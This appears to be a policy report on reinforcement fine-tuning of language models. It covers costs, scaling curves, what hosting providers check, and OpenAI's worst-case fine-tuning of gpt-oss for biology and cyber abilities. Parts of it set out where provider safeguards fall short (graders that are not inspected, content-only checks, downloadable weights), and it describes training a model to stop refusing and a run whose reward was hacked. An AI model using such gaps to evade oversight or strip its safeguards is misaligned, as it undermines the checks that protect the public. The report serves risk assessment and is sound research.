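Small open-weight models are far cheaper to fine-tune. Sagtani and Garg's study cost $8.69 on one rented graphics processor (GPU), with $3.25 for the pilot and $5.44 for the full experiment. The two full GRPO runs alone produced 15,360 rollouts, so each rollout cost less than a tenth of a cent on average. But those runs barely improved the model, so the study is better evidence of the low cost of running experiments than of the cost of improving a model.

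In Microsoft's Foundry service, a job pauses automatically when its training and grading costs reach $5,000. The customer can then deploy the latest version of the model or resume the job with no further cost limit, so the pause protects customers from unexpected bills but doesn't stop anyone willing to pay for more training.

Other projects report their compute in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). The table converts these to dollars at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, but real prices vary with the type of GPU and the length of the contract.

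| Project | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sagtani and Garg, 3 billion parameters | About 5.5 GPU-hours to repeat the training | $8.69 |
| OpenAI's billing example, o4-mini | 4 hours of training | $400 |
| Point at which Microsoft pauses a job | Depends on the job | $5,000 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 16,000 GPU-hours | About $48,000 at the assumed price |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | About $300,000 at the assumed price |
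| ResolveAI's largest jobs on Snowflake | More than 1,000 GPUs | More than $72,000 a day at the assumed price |
| Adversary assumed by Wallace and colleagues | More than 330,000 GPU-hours at the assumed price | $1 million or more |

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget, which would pay for at least three reinforcement learning runs the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's run took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. That implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, which someone who downloads a finished open-weight model gets for free.

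A project usually needs more compute than a single successful run, because it takes several attempts. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, four times as many as in their largest run.

### What drives the cost

At 4 cents a rollout, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would cost about $40 per success. At a success rate of 0.01%, each success would cost about $400, the price of OpenAI's whole example job. Raising the success rate first, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or practice on easier tasks, can therefore save far more than using a cheaper GPU.

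**Longer rollouts** cost more because the model generates tokens one at a time. OpenAI warns that hard problems take longer to train on because the model reasons for longer. Cutting the reasoning short saves money at first but can limit the final result. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the model trained with the shorter limit. Training agents costs even more, since a rollout can involve dozens of turns and the GPUs may sit idle while a tool or test program runs.

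**Group size**, the number of attempts at each problem, hardly changed the results when Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 attempts while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. The customer pays for the total, so doubling the group size doubles the cost of a step only if the number of problems stays the same. Cheng and colleagues used 512 problems a step, 16 attempts at each and 200 steps, or about 1.6 million rollouts, 160 times as many as in OpenAI's logged job.

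**Larger models** cost more per token but may need less training. Khatri and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Scout beat the smaller model's score with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many outsiders could therefore get more for their money by switching to a stronger open-weight model than by training a weak one for longer.

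**Slow graders** add to the bill because the GPUs may sit idle while waiting for grades. OpenAI says a reasoning model can take ten times as long to grade an answer as an ordinary model. Suppose the accounting firm's grader needed one minute to check each return in its accounting software. Grading 10,000 rollouts would take 167 hours one at a time, or 1.7 hours with 100 copies of the software running at once. At OpenAI's hourly price, the shorter time would still add $170 to a $400 job.

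Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Thinking Machines Lab found sufficient for reinforcement learning, can cut the work of updating the model by about a third. This would shorten OpenAI's logged step by only about 18%, because sampling and validation would take as long as before. Individuals benefit more from LoRA's lower memory use, which lets the same GPU train a bigger model.

### How gains grow with more compute

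Khatri and colleagues found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as training compute grows on a logarithmic scale:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the share before training. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

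Suppose a model starts at 10%, the ceiling is 60%, the halfway point is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 35% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 43% after 2,000, 50% after 4,000 and 54% after 8,000. Each doubling takes twice as much additional compute as the one before and produces a smaller gain.

To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and predicted the rest. The model's score on 1,000 problems held back from training stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. An evaluator could use the same method to forecast what a richer adversary would achieve. But the fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, where the curve is less regular, so an evaluator can learn little from a small job about the highest score the model could reach with more training.

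The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. When Khatri and colleagues calculated token probabilities at higher numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger change than the difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs of their best recipe. Some recipes did better early in training but worse later, and others became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. An evaluator with a poor recipe could therefore mistake a plateau for the model's limit.

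Cheng and colleagues checked forecasts on other kinds of task. They fitted two curves to 200 training steps, one that levels off and one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. Both fitted about equally well. Over the next 150 steps, the copy trained only on mathematics kept improving with each doubling, while the copy trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Forecasts up to about twice the original compute were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Those two skills matter more for computer attacks, so a developer should leave a wider margin when forecasting them.

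Most training budgets end well before the curve levels off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that most of its reinforcement learning runs covered only the early part of the curve. It also found that models with lower pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. Its models were tiny, some with only 50 million parameters, so the figures may not hold for the models an outsider would choose. But the result fits Khatri and colleagues' comparison with Scout and suggests that outsiders can get more from the same budget with each better open-weight release.

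A person can also spend money on running the model instead of training it, by allowing more attempts or longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimates that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when running the model.

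Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees that when a model can already solve a task with extra compute during use, doing so is often more efficient than further training. But it considers the data on reinforcement learning thin and thinks this kind of training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. It also argues that training can enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of compute during use would solve, though this is disputed.

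Ord's estimate concerns the general ability of very large models, while a customer usually trains on one narrow task, with almost no task-specific training beforehand. The early gains can therefore be large after only a little training. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps. Ord's comparison is more relevant to an attacker who can check every attempt automatically, because running the model more often may cost less than training it.

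### Expertise

People new to RFT can fail without realising it. If the reward stays at zero, the task may be too hard or the program that reads the model's answers may be broken, and Verma tells readers to check for both. Microsoft warns that in its own service, a job can score every answer wrongly and give no error if the grader looks for a field called "capital" and the data file calls it "reference_answer".

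Sagtani and Garg nearly had a silent failure too. Their original settings cut each training example off at 1,024 tokens. The prompts alone were longer than that, so the cutoff would have removed every answer from the SFT data. They noticed the problem when they measured the prompts, and raised the limit to 1,664 tokens.

Training can also become unstable. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent that stopped varying its answers at about step 30, which left nothing for the training to compare. In another project, on repairing software, training collapsed at first. Verma stabilized it, but the model still didn't learn, so he switched to having it learn from a stronger model.

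A hacked grader is harder to spot because the training appears to be working. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. Small tests can also mislead. Verma's ranking of several models on 36 questions changed when the test grew to 500. An evaluator who makes any of these mistakes could wrongly conclude that RFT doesn't improve a model on a dangerous task.

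Managed services remove some of these problems. Microsoft's service chooses default settings from the training data, tests the model at regular intervals, and shows the training and validation rewards. Microsoft tells customers that a large gap between the two can indicate reward hacking. Researchers at OpenHands say in Snowflake's announcement that they used to spend days to weeks managing and debugging their own GPU cluster, and now spend that time on experiments. They were already experienced, so their account shows that a service can save experts time but doesn't show that beginners can succeed with one.

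Snowflake also says its service lets AI agents customise models, which makes the work accessible "without specialized AI expertise". Sagtani and Garg's study offers some support for this vendor's claim. They disclose that a large language model helped design and run the experiments and draft the paper, under their direction. They still had to decide what to measure, and they checked the results themselves. AI assistants can write a training loop or look for an error in a log, but someone has to be able to judge whether the results are sensible.

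None of these accounts gives a success rate for beginners. OpenAI and Snowflake chose which customers to present, and Verma's book follows one practitioner. Verma also points out that research papers mostly report the small fraction of runs that worked. Jesson's test for TensorZero is a little more informative because it includes a failure, but TensorZero specialises in such software.

Researchers could measure how often amateurs succeed at RFT by giving programmers with no machine learning experience a harmless task, $1,000 and an AI assistant, and counting how many produce a model that beats the original on a test the programmers haven't seen. Until someone runs such a trial, a developer who assumes that most amateurs would fail is relying on judgement.

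### Which barriers are falling, and for whom

Compute is no longer much of a barrier for an individual running small jobs. A few dollars pay for experiments on a small open-weight model, and a few hundred could pay for a serious attempt on a larger one if the rollouts are short. Technical skill still matters, but services and AI assistants are taking over more of the work. The remaining barriers are knowledge of the field and a good grader. These barriers are lowest in areas such as software security, and much higher where an amateur couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

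A **funded group** with a few engineers and between $50,000 and $1 million could afford a run on the scale of ProRL, and at the upper end of that budget it could match DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. It could also repeat failed runs, build environments for long tasks and pay a specialist to fix unstable training. Its main difficulty would be finding willing experts in the dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues describe an adversary at the top of this range, who has strong technical skill and infrastructure and can collect specialised data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

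A **state** can buy the compute and hire both kinds of expert. Some states could train their own model from scratch, so an open-weight release saves them time and money but may not give them anything they couldn't otherwise get. But RFT cannot make slow physical experiments much faster, and a state may lack knowledge that other countries keep secret.

A large AI developer can spend far more on testing than an individual or most funded groups can spend on training. If the developer uses a strong training recipe, good tasks and a budget in the millions, and the model still can't do the dangerous task, that is good evidence that such people couldn't train the same model to do it with the methods available at the time. It is much weaker evidence about a state, which may have better data and can keep trying for longer.

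## What providers check, and what those checks measure

A company that hosts reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) can check who the customer is, what the training files contain and how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's guide to RFT on o4-mini is the most detailed published account of such checks. Whether they protect against customers who want to give a model a dangerous ability depends on what each check measures.

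### Who may open an account

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to offer certain future models only to organisations verified with a government-issued ID, according to *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025). A month later, it applied the same condition to RFT. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face, and that OpenAI accepted the pictures immediately.

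By October 2026 the process could be more demanding. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for identity verification, business verification or both. A business may have to give its legal name, registered address, tax or registration number and intended use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the applicant for compliance or other risks. One person can verify only one organisation. Verification doesn't guarantee access, since some products need a separate review. OpenAI doesn't mention fine-tuning among its reasons for requesting verification.

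Verification makes customers easier to trace and ban, which probably deters some people with bad intentions, but it doesn't show what a customer will train a model to do. The only evidence of purpose is the applicant's description and whatever the risk screening finds.

### Screening the files

When a job starts, OpenAI automatically screens the training and test files. A file that passes can go into later jobs without another wait. OpenAI gives product safety as the reason but doesn't specify what it screens for.

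Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds. The document names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and Microsoft's RFT instructions mention no safety checks, so it is unclear whether the same screening applies to o4-mini.

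Legitimate customers sometimes fail these checks. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a job that failed because Microsoft had flagged violent content in a validation file, which Ayala's organisation needed to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the filters on its deployed models, but the approval didn't cover the training checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complain that OpenAI rejected files they considered clean without explaining why. These are customers' accounts, so they don't show how often the screening makes mistakes.

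File screening covers less of an RFT job than of a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) job. In SFT, harmful training content is usually visible in the example answers. The accounting firm's RFT file would hold only tax questions and correct amounts, so screening it would reveal little about what the grader rewards.

OpenAI stores the grader's settings, including any code or instructions to a judging model, so it could inspect them, but its guide doesn't say that it does. Microsoft's endpoint graders and graders on Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker can run outside the provider's service, where they are harder to inspect.

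### Assessing the finished model

After training, OpenAI assesses the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories:

- advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- threatening harassment
- hate
- threatening hate
- highly sensitive data
- sensitive data
- instructions for illicit acts
- propaganda
- instructions for self-harm
- expressions of intent to self-harm
- sexual content involving minors
- other sexual content
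- violence

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories were responsible. If a customer pauses a job, OpenAI runs its normal safety screening on the snapshot of the partly trained model before the customer can use it. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, because its categories may not cover everything that matters for a particular use.

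Microsoft similarly simulates conversations with the tuned model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories it uses for the data. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training.

A pass or fail near the threshold means little, because the result depends partly on chance. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, but suppose it tested 100 prompts in a category and blocked any model that failed more than five. A model that gives a disallowed answer 4% of the time would be blocked in 21% of tests, and one that does so 6% of the time would pass in 44%.

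Small changes in training can also affect safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints from two base models and, as its title indicates, found that safety scores were inconsistent across random seeds and lengths of training. The provider's test can change too. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports repeating a job with the same data, seed and settings, and the new model failing checks that the earlier one had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

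### Content and capability

OpenAI's 13 categories describe content a model might produce. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model can accomplish when someone tries to get its best performance, so the same model can appear safe by one measure and dangerous by the other.

Suppose a security company uses RFT to train a model to find flaws in its clients' software, and the model's success rate on capture-the-flag exercises rises from 10% to 60%. The tuned model still declines to write threats or help with a crime. It passes every content category, as it should, because the company has done nothing wrong. But if the developer had argued that the base model was safe because it scored below 50% on those exercises, that argument would no longer hold for the tuned copy. By contrast, a model that a publisher tunes on horror stories might fail the violence category, although it is no better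 at attacking a computer network than before.

The category for illicit acts comes closest to a capability test, because it covers advice on how to commit them. But the check is whether the model gives such advice, and OpenAI doesn't describe any test of whether the advice would work. A model that gives useless instructions could therefore fail, while a far more knowledgeable model that declines to answer would pass.

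Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and one other model, and warns that fine-tuning can compromise their safety guardrails. A content check on the finished model can catch that loss. But Goemans and colleagues define inability as the absence of a capability even without safeguards, so a model's continued refusals don't support an argument that it lacks a capability.

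OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe any test of whether a customer's training has increased a model's dangerous capabilities, though OpenAI may run one without publishing it. Microsoft's checks on GPT-4 fine-tuning measure harmful content, although Microsoft introduced them partly to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes.

Microsoft's leaderboards for comparing Foundry models already include a capability test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which is a set of questions about cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. Microsoft tells customers that a higher score means more knowledge of dangerous capabilities. Its description of the fine-tuning checks doesn't include this benchmark. Adding it to those checks would catch some changes, especially after SFT on new material, but a test of knowledge could easily miss the gains in reliability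 from RFT.

Repeating a practical test would be more informative. A provider could give each tuned model 50 security exercises with 20 attempts at each, and compare the result with the base model's. That is 1,000 rollouts, a tenth of the number in OpenAI's logged training job. They would cost about $40 at that job's price per rollout, but security exercises would cost more because they take many steps. The provider would also have to run the target computers. A quick test with standard prompts would still underestimate what a determined customer could get from the model.

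A hosted service also produces some evidence of capability as a by-product. At each validation step, OpenAI stores the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores as an evaluation, so that the customer can follow the training. This record would show how much the accounting firm's model had improved at tax questions, or how much another customer's model had improved at a security task. The scores are only as reliable as the customer's grader, but a provider could use them to decide which tuned models to examine more closely. OpenAI presents them as a tool for customers and doesn't say that it uses them for safety.

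### What the other providers publish

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets Bedrock customers run RFT on its own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Customers write the grader as code, which runs on Amazon's Lambda service, or as instructions to a judging model. AWS recommends a grader that finishes within seconds and makes few calls to outside services. Its guide to the method doesn't mention any safety check.

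AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests find training materials that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms, though Bedrock's list of models for RFT doesn't include any from Anthropic. The June 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says classifiers may look for harmful content in what customers send to fine-tuned models and what the models return. AWS can suspend customers who don't respond to questions about possible violations. It may also bill customers for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find responses that break another developer's terms. The October version of the abuse detection page for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud doesn't mention fine-tuned models, which could reflect a change of policy or a difference between regions.

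Thinking Machines Lab relies more on its contract. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) makes the customer responsible for the training data and requires them to follow an acceptable use policy. The lab has the right "but not the obligation" to monitor use of the service, by automated or manual review, so the terms don't commit it to looking for dangerous training. It can suspend an account immediately for breaking the policy or posing a security risk.

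Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, the product page for its service, doesn't describe any check on files, graders or finished models.

| Provider | Identity of the customer | Training files | Grader | Finished model | Dangerous capabilities after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ID, business checks or both | Automated screening | Not stated | 13 content categories | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Not stated | Four content categories, on named GPT-4 models | Not stated | The same four categories | Not stated |
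| Amazon | Not stated | Automated tests against Anthropic's terms | Not stated | Automated tests against other developers' terms | Not stated |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Accurate account details, with no ID check stated | Right to review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Snowflake | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means the provider's public description of its service doesn't mention a check. The provider may still carry it out, but an outside reviewer has no published evidence that any of the five providers screens graders or repeats capability evaluations after a customer's training.

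Privacy promises may be part of the reason. Microsoft doesn't store training data for its safety evaluations and keeps only a verdict of deployable or not deployable. AWS's June text says that its abuse detection involves no human review of what customers send or receive. Thinking Machines Lab is allowed to use customers' content only to provide the service and comply with the law. Businesses with confidential data want such promises, but the promises make it harder for providers to study what their customers' models have learned to do.

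Providers can also relax a content rule for a customer they trust. AWS lets organisations with an approved business case adjust the moderation of two Nova models in four areas, including safety and security, but controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed (*Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). Content rules depend on who is asking and why, whereas a capability test should give the same result for any customer.

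### Where control ends

Blocking deployment works only while the provider holds the tuned weights. OpenAI could refuse to serve a tuned o4-mini, and the customer had no copy to run elsewhere. Amazon has similar control over a tuned Nova model, because Bedrock keeps customised models in AWS-managed storage, according to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*.

If AWS refuses to deploy a tuned copy of either of the two open-weight models on Bedrock, the customer can still repeat the training elsewhere. The models' developers therefore can't use the checks at AWS, or at any other host, as evidence about what outsiders will do with the models.

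Under its terms, Thinking Machines Lab may choose to let Tinker customers download certain open models along with the changes they have made to them. The lab's own models are excluded unless it agrees otherwise in writing, though it has since released the weights of two, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Once a tuned model is on the customer's own computers, the lab can no longer monitor its use or switch it off. The customer can also keep training it, so the version that was checked may no longer be the one in use.

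Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who downloads the lab's models and also covers modified versions. The lab could take legal action against a company that broke these licence terms, if it found out, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than ordinary access to a model, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor customers, maintain guardrails and withdraw access. Stanford HAI argued that closed models which customers can fine-tune are much closer to open models in risk, but it made that judgement in the GPT-3.5 period, before providers offered RFT.

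The disagreement is partly about how much providers use the control they have. A host that examined customers' tasks, graders and validation scores, and retested suspicious models for dangerous capabilities, would have an advantage over a developer that had released its weights. If a host only checks the content of the finished model's answers, its service is closer to an open release in terms of capabilities, although it can still close an account when it learns of misuse.

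## OpenAI's test of worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They then tested it for dangerous abilities. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated potential harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do after someone retrains it.

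Wallace and colleagues wanted to know whether such training could bring gpt-oss to the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also wanted to know whether releasing gpt-oss would give outsiders clearly more dangerous abilities than existing open-weight models did.

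### The assumed attacker and the comparison models

The assumed attacker, described earlier, has strong technical skill and a seven-figure compute budget but can't train a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that would cost $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum, so compute alone doesn't explain the limit. But this estimate excludes data, staff and failed runs, and an attacker would need the expertise to put them to use.

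Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss with the system OpenAI uses to train its o-series reasoning models. Few outsiders have a system as good, so in this respect the test was more demanding than most real attacks would be.

OpenAI mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. If the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below High as well. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and for security it used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from mid-2025, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, none of which it retrained.

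OpenAI's framework also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues didn't train gpt-oss to do this, because they thought it was far from the framework's High level and had been trained on many such tasks before release.

### Biology

For biology, OpenAI continued reinforcement learning on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and let it use a web browser during training. The data included public and in-house biology questions, web research tasks, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI added the exercises because the model lagged furthest behind experts on this skill in early experiments. It also trained the model to stop refusing, which other researchers had already shown to be possible with open-weight models.

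Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The table sets the final model against experts and o3 on OpenAI's four main ones.

| What the test asks for | Expert score used for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, as multiple choice | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | Below | One point above |
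| Debugging published protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Debugging unpublished protocols that experts wrote out | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of experts | Below | Below |

On the test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused the questions. Training raised its score above the experts', but much of that gain came from answering at all, so a large gain may reveal little new ability. Refusals are irrelevant to whether a model lacks a capability, so a fair comparison starts from a version of the model that answers.

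Refusals were rare on the other three tests, so gains there must have come from something else. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing, although they think its knowledge of biology also improved. An evaluator who gave a non-refusing version of gpt-oss a browser would probably have found much of this ability without any biology training. Search also mattered far more than training in Zhai and colleagues' experiment.

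The model still did worse than the experts at debugging published protocols, even after training on exercises made for that skill. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42%.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI's model card, which also covers SecureBio's agent tasks and manual testing, the model was below o3 in reliability and depth. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model, but usually by a small margin. On most tests, some existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss as released.

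Wallace and colleagues also looked for easier ways to raise the scores. Asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer didn't help. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology collections, which it had not done for o4-mini. To check whether gpt-oss had lost knowledge as a result, Wallace and colleagues compared the two models and found no sign that gpt-oss was weaker in biology. That suggests more pretraining on biology might not bring quick gains either. But the two models differ in many other ways, and halving a collection removes much less than filtering it out entirely. Wallace and colleagues list restoring the filtered material as something that might raise the scores.

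### Computer security

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag security exercises, some rated from school to college level and others unrated. The model had a terminal, standard security software and a browser that blocked sites with solutions. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

After training, the score on the professional exercises rose slightly, but within the error bars. OpenAI reports that the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

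They also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to combine several steps into a complete attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report that some models succeeded when given hints, while the model card reports that none did. This may be because the card covers the released version and the paper covers a slightly earlier one.

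Removing refusals and browsing the web had helped most in biology, but neither could help much on the security tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on them. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, with the model wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, or dropping a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a bit more practice on security exercises changed so little.

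OpenAI tried three other ways to raise the security scores, and none added more than four points. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. The second was the same, except that gpt-oss first reworded those attempts in its own style. The third was to generate several possible next actions at each step and let the model choose among them.

The third was simply to allow more attempts. To forecast how far that could go, they fitted this formula to their results:

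$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here p is the success rate on a single attempt, and α measures how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula is the one used earlier for pass@k. If α is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. When p is 5%, 367 independent attempts would almost certainly include a success, but with α at 0.5 the chance of at least one success is only 63%.

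Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker working on a live network.

### Limits of the security result

The small gain in security is weaker evidence against the effectiveness of reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) than it first appears, partly because of the training data. The model could learn only from exercises it solved some of the time, and it already did well on the easy ones, so fewer than 264 were useful, perhaps far fewer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the set was small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

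The model also never practised on the ranges. It scored 0% on them, so its skill on short exercises didn't carry over to longer attacks, but the result doesn't show what practice on longer attacks would have done. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each range, and 30 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. If the rate were the same on all five ranges, the 150 failures together would lower that limit to 2%.

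OpenAI reports pass@12 for the security exercises, which could hide a gain in reliability. Pass@12 is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so a model that solves an exercise 20% of the time already scores 93% on it. If training raised its success rate to 75%, its pass@12 score could rise by only 7 points, although an attacker with one attempt would be almost four times as likely to succeed. Pass@1 would better measure any gain in reliability from RFT. Pass@12 is more useful for detecting new abilities, and it detected few here.

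Testing only one training run per field has a similar drawback. Khatri and colleagues found that performance with a poor recipe can level off well below what a good one reaches. OpenAI's researchers know their own system and checked their settings with colleagues, so they are less likely than an outside evaluator to have chosen a poor recipe. They also used simple tools, and they cite earlier work in which more elaborate software around the model, such as helper agents that take on parts of a task, improved results.

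### Limits of the comparison with other models

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. Doing so would probably have shrunk gpt-oss's lead, so the omission doesn't weaken their claim that releasing gpt-oss added little danger to what was already available. But the study measured the worst case for only one model. A retrained Kimi K2 might have been more dangerous than a retrained gpt-oss, and anyone could already download Kimi K2.

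A comparison with existing models can also justify a long series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, until one of them is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The conclusion that gpt-oss is below High depends on the comparison with o3 and on OpenAI's thresholds, and outsiders can't check how far below the threshold the model was. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them.

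According to METR, the test of debugging published protocols mattered so much because it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert score. One outside reviewer suggested dropping the test because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would leave a major gap in the evidence. If the test is a poor measure of laboratory help, the case for placing gpt-oss below High is much weaker.

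### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI gave METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang an early draft and details of the data, and answered their questions in a one-hour session. These reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. It added training data on debugging protocols, built a new test from unpublished protocols, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It declined to rerun every test with the more elaborate best-of-several method because it expected little extra gain.

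METR's review was narrower than an independent test would have been. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its report to OpenAI for approval. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but changed no conclusions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't train the model itself or assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

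OpenAI also excluded some downstream actors from its study. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then adapt that model with much less work, and the start-up might have more data and money than the attacker in OpenAI's study.

The review also shows that OpenAI had tried the same kind of training on o4-mini, the model on which it was then selling RFT. OpenAI shared preliminary results and transcripts with the reviewers, but its model card lists the benchmark results as non-public. Those results would be direct evidence of what a determined customer might have achieved if OpenAI's checks had failed. The published paper instead uses o4-mini to study the effect of cutting biology data.

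Wallace and colleagues reworded their conclusion in the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The original abstract says the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, while the later one says the results led the researchers to believe that the release adds only "limited" new harm. The two abstracts otherwise report the same findings.

### Other experiments with security training

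Some experiments on other models found larger gains. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, published three months before the gpt-oss study, looked at how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports gains of more than 40% on one set of capture-the-flag exercises for less than $36 of compute. The attacker could spend the money adapting the agent beforehand or running it for longer, so the figure doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone. The paper recommends that evaluators increase the attacker's effort until the score stops rising.

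*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) used GRPO on exercises that a program generates in large numbers, and reports a significant improvement. Generating exercises this way avoids the shortage that Wallace and colleagues faced, but only for one kind of puzzle.

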